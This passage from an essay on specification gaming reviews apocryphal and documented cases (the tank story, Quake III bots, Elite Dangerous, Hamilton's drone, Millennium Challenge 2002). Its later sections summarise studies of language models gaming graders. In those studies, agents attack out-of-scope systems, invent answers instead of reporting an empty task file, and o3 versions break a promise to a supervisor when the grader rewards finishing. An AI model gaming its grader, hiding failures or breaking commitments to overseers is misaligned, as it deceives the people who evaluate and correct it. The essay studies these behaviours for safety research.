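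Even if the story were true, the fault would lie in the training data, not the objective, because the score counted correct labels, which is what the Army wanted. If 50 photographs show tanks in sunshine and 50 show empty woods under cloud, a network that uses only brightness gets all 100 right. On a new set of 100, with half of each kind in each sort of weather, it gets 50 right. The same score therefore reveals the failure when the photographs are better, and training on those photographs fixes it. A program that games its objective keeps scoring well on new cases, as the fighter that never shoots would in new fights. Gwern argues that a wrong reward is the more dangerous fault, because more data doesn't correct it and a better algorithm only makes the program more effective at the wrong goal.

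The distinction is less clear for loopholes in a simulator. Feldt's braking controllers would also have failed on a real runway, like the tank network in new weather. But the tank network was limited to the photographs its makers supplied, while an optimiser in a simulator generates its own situations and can keep returning to those the simulator models incorrectly.

Faults like the one in the tank story do occur. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects preserved in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days, and the classifier relied on them instead of the insects. The Soviet army had a similar problem in the Second World War with dogs trained to attack tanks. The dogs had practised on Soviet tanks and ran to those instead of the German ones, apparently because they recognised the smell of the fuel.

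### Peaceful bots in Quake III

*Quake III Arena* is a shooting game in which computer-controlled players, or bots, can take the place of people. According to PCR's *Game's bots evolved to do absolutely nothing after four years* (2013), a user of the message board 4chan claimed that he had set up a pirate server in 2007 with 16 bots in an endless fight, and that he came back in 2011 to find them doing nothing. He reported a 512-megabyte file of learned tactics for each bot, 8 gigabytes in all. HuffPost UK's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War* traces the story to the same anonymous thread. The Independent's *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world peace?* quotes the poster's guess that the bots had learned to "make a peace and to stand there for an eternity".

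No named witness supports any of this, and the numbers are suspicious. Sixteen bots that had learned from different experiences would be unlikely to produce files of exactly the same size. The original game was also a 32-bit program, limited to 4 gigabytes of memory, so it could not have held all those tactics at once.

Sanglard's *Quake 3 Source Code Review* explains that the game's makers needed bots as opponents for people playing alone. In ordinary play, the bots follow rules and preferences that a programmer wrote in advance, and they do not accumulate tactics. Peace, the supposed lesson, would also have been a strange one to learn, because players win by killing. Standing still scores nothing, and a bot that started shooting among 15 motionless opponents would have taken the lead. Peace could have been a good policy only if the scoring had counted survival instead of kills.

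The poster may still have seen 16 idle bots. A fault in a server that had run unattended for years would explain that without any learning. Better evidence that agents can learn to avoid a fight comes from StarCraft II, where researchers could examine the agents, the rewards and the software boundary.

### Superweapons in Elite Dangerous

The events behind the *Elite Dangerous* story did happen. In May 2016 the British company Frontier released an update to this online space game that made its computer-controlled ships harder to beat and gave them access to upgraded weapons. Players were soon losing ships within seconds. According to Eurogamer's *Elite* (2016), Frontier removed almost all the upgrades from the computer-controlled ships, released a fix in early June and refunded the insurance costs of players who had lost ships.

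The press had a more exciting explanation. Kotaku UK's headline was *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016). Frontier had unintentionally encouraged this reading. In its *NPC AI update*, the company blamed a networking issue that "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities" (an NPC is a computer-controlled character). It joked in the same announcement that the AI had not become sentient, but "allowed" still suggests that the AI had taken advantage of an opportunity.

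Mark Allen, the programmer who found the fault, explained it in a forum thread, *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Each weapon in the game has 40 to 50 values, such as range and rate of fire, and the program keeps a pointer to where those values are in memory. When a computer-controlled ship moved out of one player's range, another player's machine could take over running it. During the handover, the pointer could end up pointing to a different weapon's values. A railgun could then fire 12 shots at once, like a shotgun. In one of Allen's tests, a huge plasma gun fired on every frame of the animation because the program was treating it as a continuous laser.

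The wrong values always belonged to some real weapon, so the program's error checks did not flag them. Human players never had the problem because their ships never pass from one machine to another. Sometimes the extra shots were only visual and did no damage.

These combinations came from an ordinary bug, like the armed kangaroos in the Australian helicopter simulator. The ships had not chosen them, and no scoring system had favoured them. The update had also deliberately made the ships better fighters, which probably made it easier to mistake the two changes for one. Even so, the AI Incident Database lists the episode as an AI incident, and Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* says that algorithms exploited flaws in the game's rules "to invent powerful new weapons".

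### Whether it matters that a story is false

Several people DefenseScoop consulted defended Hamilton's thought experiment. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, said it showed that the department was thinking about safety problems before it had even built a simulation. Scharre called it a good thought experiment because the military should try to anticipate surprising behaviour. Some people who tell the tank story have gone further. Neil Fraser conceded in 1998 that the story might be apocryphal but wrote that "it doesn't really matter", because it illustrated the problem with neural networks so well.

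The defence holds for a thought experiment that is presented as one. Anyone can check the sums for the drone and see that a particular combination of rules and points would reward an attack on the operator. That result is valid even if nobody has run the experiment. A designer who does the sums can also change the reward before training starts, which is easier than waiting for the drone to discover the exploit.

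But the sums cannot be used to work out how often training would lead an agent to the trick, or how long that would take. Hamilton's audience thought he was describing an actual run, in which a drone in an Air Force simulator had found two ways around its operator. He was only half right when he later said that nobody needed to run the experiment. The danger can be shown to be possible without a run, but its likelihood depends on the simulator and on how the agent explores. Building such a simulator now would answer part of the question, though the programmer would have to put a vulnerable operator on the map, and that choice would determine much of the result.

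Gwern thinks people should stop telling the tank story, even as a teaching aid. The story doesn't show students how common biased data is, and it suggests that neural networks are toys whose mistakes are funny and easy to spot. Researchers who build tools to detect biased data also need real failures to test them on. Dietterich knew the story and still made the same mistake, which he found very embarrassing.

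False cases can also make people doubt the true ones. The *Wired* list puts *Elite Dangerous* alongside real experiments, including the robot hand that fooled its human judges. A reader who looks up the spaceships and learns that the cause was a misdirected pointer has some reason to distrust the rest. Shanahan described a different effect, in which people who already distrusted military AI took Hamilton's story as proof and answered the correction by saying it could have happened. These are impressions rather than measurements, but both effects would make it harder to discuss the documented cases on their merits.

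Speakers who want to make Hamilton's point can use a real example, such as Charles Ofria's self-copying programs, which evolved to cheat the test he used to remove fast copiers.

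## What the cases have in common and what lists of them can show

Victoria Krakovna, lead author of DeepMind's article on specification gaming, has kept a public list of real examples since April 2018. She combined several collections, including Gwern's and Lehman's, and let anyone submit a new case through an online form. The list began with 30 examples, and readers added 20 more. One archived copy of the spreadsheet has 74 lines, including headings, so it holds at most about 70 cases.

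Krakovna lists only cases in which a program satisfied its stated objective in a way that is clearly a hack. She leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising or poor. Other people found and described most of the cases, and she put their summaries into a common format. She estimated that the first 50 took her about ten hours, or 12 minutes each, which is too little time to check a case against the original experiment.

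The entries on combat and military equipment include Eurisko's fleets, Feldt's braking controllers and the *Elite Dangerous* superweapons. The superweapons should not be on the list, because they came from a misdirected pointer and involved no optimiser. An entry on the list is a good reason to look up the original source but can't replace it.

Krakovna uses the list for research and to persuade people that safety problems are hard. People who hear one example tend to reply that the designer could just close the loophole. That reply is much less convincing after 50 examples, because each loophole looks obvious only in hindsight and the next one is usually somewhere else. The cases have to be real and varied for this purpose, but they do not have to be common.

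### What is missing from a list

A list of exploits leaves out the training runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often exploits occur. If 70 cases came from 1,000 runs, the rate would be 7%, and if they came from a million runs, it would be 0.007%, but nobody knows which is closer. For the same reason, the list can't show whether evolution produces exploits more often than reinforcement learning, or whether combat simulators are more prone to them than other simulators. A category may have many entries because it had many experiments, or because its researchers were keener to share such cases.

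Krakovna says the list is popular partly because it is fun, and notes that people share their favourite examples on social media. This helps spread the idea but distorts the sample. Suppose optimisers have produced 100 funny exploits and 1,000 dull ones, and researchers write up half of the funny ones but only 1% of the dull ones. The list would then contain 50 funny cases and 10 dull ones, so more than 80% of its entries would be funny, compared with 9% of all the exploits.

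Publicity also brings in more cases. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about the list, reports that recent attention led to a number of new submissions. The list may therefore grow quickly in a year when journalists write about it, even if programs game their objectives no more often than before.

The published cases leave out exploits that nobody noticed and the many failures that military developers keep secret. They therefore overrepresent exploits that are easy to see, in projects whose researchers were free to talk about them. This could give a designer the false impression that watching a few replays is enough to catch exploits.

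### Two gaps between the score and the real world

Most of the cases have the same basic structure. A designer cares about what a program will do in some real setting, while the optimiser maximises a score in a simulator. For any behaviour, let

- *W* be its worth to the designer in the real setting,
- *V* be its value in the simulator, meaning what the designer would think it worth if the simulated events were real, and
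- *S* be its score.

The amount by which the score exaggerates the behaviour's real worth is then

*S* − *W* = (*V* − *W*) + (*S* − *V*).

The simulator gap, *V* − *W*, is large when a behaviour works in the simulator but would fail outside it. The scoring gap, *S* − *V*, is large when the program scores well without doing what the designer wanted, even in the simulator. *S*, *V* and *W* need the same units, and one way to do this is to choose a scale on which they are equal for the behaviour the designer intended.

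The invented fighter from earlier can illustrate both. Suppose that its designer wants a kill after 20 seconds, which is worth 120 points, and that a fight without a kill is worth nothing.

| What the fighter does | *S* | *V* | *W* | Simulator gap | Scoring gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a kill that would work in a real fight | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Never shoots | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
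| Makes a kill with a shot that only the simulator allows | 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

An optimiser selects behaviours only by *S*, so it doesn't favour high real worth over a large gap. A long enough search is likely to find even a very rare loophole. If one behaviour in 10,000 has a huge gap, a search that tries 100 behaviours at random has a 1% chance of finding it, one that tries 10,000 has a 63% chance, and one that tries 100,000 is almost certain to find it. The optimiser then favours that behaviour because its *S* is high.

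The documented cases can be sorted by which gap was larger.

| Case | Larger gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover | Scoring | The enemy survived while the points for damage increased |
| StarCraft agents that left the controlled area | Scoring | The game's own player did the fighting |
| NetHack agent that "reached" the Oracle | Scoring | The success check accepted a hallucinated Oracle |
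| OpenAI's agents in ExploitGym | Scoring | They planned to pass off false solutions as real ones |
| Feldt's braking controllers | Simulator | Enormous forces counted as zero |
| Doom agent that extinguished fireballs | Simulator | The real game has no such move |
| Hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes | Simulator | The physics left out an opposing force |
| Lockheed Martin's dogfighting program | Both | Training fights used ten times the health, and the reward for shooting faded at close range |
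| Heron's head-on attacks | Simulator, for a crewed fighter | Collisions and lasting damage cost nothing |

Some of these choices are debatable. Baker's team never meant to deploy its hide-and-seek agents in the real world, so *W* has to stand for what would happen under real physics. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are odder because the simulator gap was large even though the network was not a simulation. The testers wanted a break-in at an invented company, but breaking into a real one did harm.

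A designer can often spot a scoring gap by watching a replay, because the events shown are not the ones the designer wanted. A replay helps much less with a simulator gap, because the simulated events look like success. Finding a simulator gap requires running the behaviour in a more accurate simulator or in reality.

Krakovna has used her examples to draw a different distinction, between badly designed rewards and badly implemented ones. A boat-racing program on her list exploited a poorly defined score. A program playing the arcade game Q*bert found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points. Both cases have a large scoring gap, but fixing the boat race required a better-defined score, while fixing Q*bert required only a correction to the code.

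### Four features that the cases might share

Many of the combat exploits depended on losses having no lasting consequences. The Traveller tournament restored Lenat's fleet after each battle, and AlphaDogfight gave Heron's program full health at the start of each fight. In Payne's nuclear crises, a player who was about to lose on points had nothing to lose by launching a strike. Making losses carry over would remove much of the advantage of these tactics. But the lack of consequences explains reckless behaviour, not specification gaming in general. Feldt penalised his controllers for each limit they broke, and they did well because the simulator miscalculated the force, while the invented fighter that never shoots takes no risks at all.

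Extreme designs are also common, but they are only a reason to look more closely. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100, an evolved lens was more than 20 metres thick, and the tic-tac-toe player claimed squares absurdly far away. Ordinary optimisation produces extremes too. When both the objective and the limits are linear, a best solution always lies at a corner of the permitted region, where several limits apply at once, and a sensible budget for a real navy might well lie at such a corner. Some exploits, meanwhile, look moderate. Eurisko's trick with the crew rule added two people to a ship that needed 99, and Lockheed's program turned away at a distance that an observer might have thought sensible.

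Simulations often replace physics with simple rules. A Traveller crew of 370 fell to 100 after one hit because the rules rounded down to a power of ten. AlphaDogfight replaced bullets with a cone and the ground with a line at 1,000 feet. Such shortcuts create sudden jumps and actions without penalties that don't occur in nature. They account for most cases with a large simulator gap but few with a large scoring gap. OpenAI's agents in ExploitGym attacked real software on real computers, with no simplified physics involved.

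The last candidate explanation is ignorance of what the rules represent, which Lenat thought had helped Eurisko. A program that doesn't know the intention behind the rules will ignore it, but a program trying to score may do so even when it knows the intention. Language models are a clear exception to this explanation, which seemed a good general one until recently. OpenAI's agents could read the rules, described their own attack as out of scope and went ahead. Lenat was another exception, since he understood that Eurisko's designs were unrealistic and entered them anyway.

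None of the four features appears in every case. All the cases share a gap between the score and what the designers intended, and a search good enough to find that gap, but this is close to the definition of specification gaming. The features are more useful as a checklist. If a simulator restores every loser and replaces physics with a table, its designer should expect a long search to find exploits.

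### Whose intention did the program defeat?

Eurisko's tournament fleets were not specification gaming by the test that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use, which depends only on what developers and users intended. Lenat was both developer and user, and he wanted to win. The tournament was the real setting for him, and Eurisko's practice battles followed the same rules, so both gaps were close to zero.

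Game Designers' Workshop had written rules for fights between plausible starships, and Eurisko's fleets exploited the difference between those rules and a realistic battle. The fleets therefore gamed the designers' rules but not Eurisko's own objective. Only the heuristic H59 gamed that objective, by gaining credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

This matters outside science fiction because military contests also divide the roles. A company that enters a simulated dogfight wants to win, as Lenat did. The agency that runs it is closer to the rule-writers, because it wants to learn about air combat. A tactic that exploits the simulator can satisfy the company and still mislead the agency. If the agency later buys the program, it will also get the tactic, and the company will have had little reason to mention the problem.

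People also search rulebooks for loopholes, and the 1981 runner-up arrived at a similar fleet without Eurisko. Human players normally stop sooner, partly because they get tired and partly because they have to face their opponents afterwards. A computer that simulates battles all night has neither limit, so it may differ from human players more in how long it searches than in how it searches.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

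The best-known military dispute of this sort involved human commanders. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US war game that combined live exercises with computer simulation. It ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, involved 13,000 troops and cost $250 million. Congress had ordered the game as a way to explore the problems American forces would face in wars after 2010. The American side, Blue, faced a Persian Gulf state called Red, commanded by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general.

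Blue was strong in electronic surveillance, so Van Riper avoided sending anything it could intercept. He used motorcycle messengers to carry orders and light signals to launch aircraft. After Blue sent an ultimatum, he located its fleet with small boats and attacked first. Massed cruise missiles overwhelmed the fleet's sensors and sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier and five of Blue's six amphibious ships. In a real war, more than 20,000 people would have died. Small boats, some of them on suicide missions, then sank another large part of the fleet.

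The organisers stopped the game, refloated the ships and changed the rules. They ordered Red to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade Red to shoot down aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper quit as commander partway through. He said the organisers had rigged the game to make their new ideas about warfare appear to work.

Van Riper's attack resembles Eurisko's fleets in that he wanted to win, ignored the approach his opponents expected, and had his options restricted by the organisers in response. But messengers, surprise and massed missiles are available in a real war, so an enemy who used them would not be exploiting a rulebook. A war game should expose vulnerability to such tactics.

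Part of his success may still have come from a simulator gap. Errors in the simulation placed Blue's ships unrealistically close to Red's forces, glitches weakened the ships' defences against missiles, and Blue received intelligence late. Blue also had more realistic handicaps, which a real fleet might face in peacetime. The organisers kept the fleet near the shore to avoid disrupting real shipping, and the many neutral ships and aircraft nearby limited its use of automatic defences. The organisers could have tested how much the faults mattered by correcting them and letting Van Riper attack again without new restrictions.

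General Peter Pace gave a good reason for the restart. If Blue had stayed out after the first day, its forces would have sat idle for the other 13, and bringing it back allowed 13 more days of experiment. This justifies refloating the ships, but not dictating the result. The command that ran the exercise later acknowledged in its report that Red had been constrained to the point where "the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory.

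A scripted victory is no evidence about the ideas under test, because Blue would win whether they were good or bad. A spokesman nevertheless said that the game had validated all of Blue's major concepts. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, who ran the exercise, defended the restrictions as necessary for parts of the experiment. Some of them may have been, since troops can't practise a landing if the enemy has already shot down their aircraft. But if the organisers counted validated concepts as success, they had the larger scoring gap. They needed no computer program to get the result a good concept would have produced while leaving the concept untested.

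### Measuring how often it happens

Researchers can avoid the problems of a list by choosing the tasks in advance and counting every run. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt did an early study of this kind, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four environments with deliberately flawed rewards and varied the agents' abilities, for example by training them longer or giving them larger neural networks. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In some cases this happened abruptly once an agent passed a certain level of ability, so tests on weaker agents would have given no warning.

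Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues counted cases of specification gaming in language models. In one of their eight settings, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model games the test if it invents an answer that passes a loose check and doesn't report the empty file. In another setting, the model plays a salesperson who can reach a quota only by recording an invalid sale.

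Some settings need a comparison because the suspicious action could also be innocent. For instance, a customer-service model should send every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers measured how much more often it omitted the link for hostile customers than for friendly ones. If it omitted the link for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate would be 20%. A model that omitted the link only by accident would score about zero.

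They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had further trained the first model to produce the second, partly with reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The researchers suggest that the increase was larger in coding because much of the training consisted of coding tasks. But some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in the harder settings to game them, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness to cheat.

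### Separating the grader from the developer

A count of bad actions doesn't show why a model took them. The model may have learned a particular trick, or its goal may be to get a high grade from whatever grades its work. These are hard to tell apart, because a model whose goal is to do the task and one whose goal is a high grade behave identically as long as the grader rewards doing the task.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that mentioned neither preference.

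Suppose the two styles are A and B. The measure is

(rate of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A).

A positive result means the model tends to side with the grader. The documents have to describe both preferences because a model that learned only about the grader's might assume users wanted the same thing. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It mostly identified the right party, but did less well with a model trained to please users.

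The method was applied to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
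|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on whether it expected honesty to earn a good grade. When it believed the grader wanted the task finished, it broke promises at a high rate, close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. Believing that the grader wanted honesty changed its behavior a great deal.

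Højmark and colleagues also tested the model gpt-oss-120b before and after training that taught it to cheat. On one style of programming, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 points to 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, so learning to cheat does not affect every model equally.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the main result. Olmo also showed the smallest increase in gaming among Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' four pairs. The version of Olmo they used had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning, which may have left less room for a change. So far the effect has been found only in particular models, and in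 o3 it could also depend on the amount of training or the kind of tasks.

The method would be useless for Eurisko or Feldt's controllers, which had no beliefs about a grader and so couldn't try to please one. It suits the kind of agent that attacked Hugging Face to get details of a scorer.

### Predicting which exploits will spread

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection closely enough for researchers to borrow the mathematics of natural selection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicted how common a behaviour would become in a language model called Beam from two measurements made before reinforcement learning began. These were how often the model already behaved that way and the behaviour's advantage *g*, which is how many standard deviations its rewards were above those of the alternatives.

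Their equation describes the log-odds of the behaviour, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of runs in which it appears. In the simplest equation of this type, each batch of training adds a constant times *g* to the log-odds. Suppose each batch adds 0.01 and an exploit starts in 1% of runs.

| Batches of training | Share of runs with the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 240 | 10% |
| 460 | 50% |
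| 680 | 90% |
| 920 | 99% |

A developer who looked only at the first 240 batches might dismiss the exploit as a rare oddity. With a negative advantage, the same equation makes the exploit die out. Beam's developers correctly predicted whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour under different reward functions. But they forecast misbehaviours that a grader could detect, so an exploit that the grader also missed would be missing from their data and from Krakovna's list.

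Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough.

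A small calculation shows why variety might have this effect. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which works only there and starts with a weight of 1 in 100. The model also has a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, which starts with a weight of 1 in a million. Training lasts 200 rounds, and each round in which a strategy works multiplies its weight by about 1.105 (e^0.1). The habit works in all 200 rounds, but each trick works only in the rounds in its own environment.

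| Number of environments | Rounds that help each trick | Result in any one environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | The trick is 10,000 times as common as the habit |
| 2 | 100 | The habit is about twice as common as the trick |
| 4 | 50 | The habit is about 330 times as common as the trick |

The calculation assumes that the habit earns as much reward as the trick wherever both work. This favors the habit, which takes effort and sometimes leads to wrong guesses. The calculation also applies only to a model that can think about its grader. A dogfighting program that receives only positions and speeds is more likely to learn a trick.

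Researchers could measure how often combat agents game their specifications by defining gaming in advance, training many agents from different random starting points, and publishing every run, including the uneventful ones. Even if none of 100 agents learned to stall, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.
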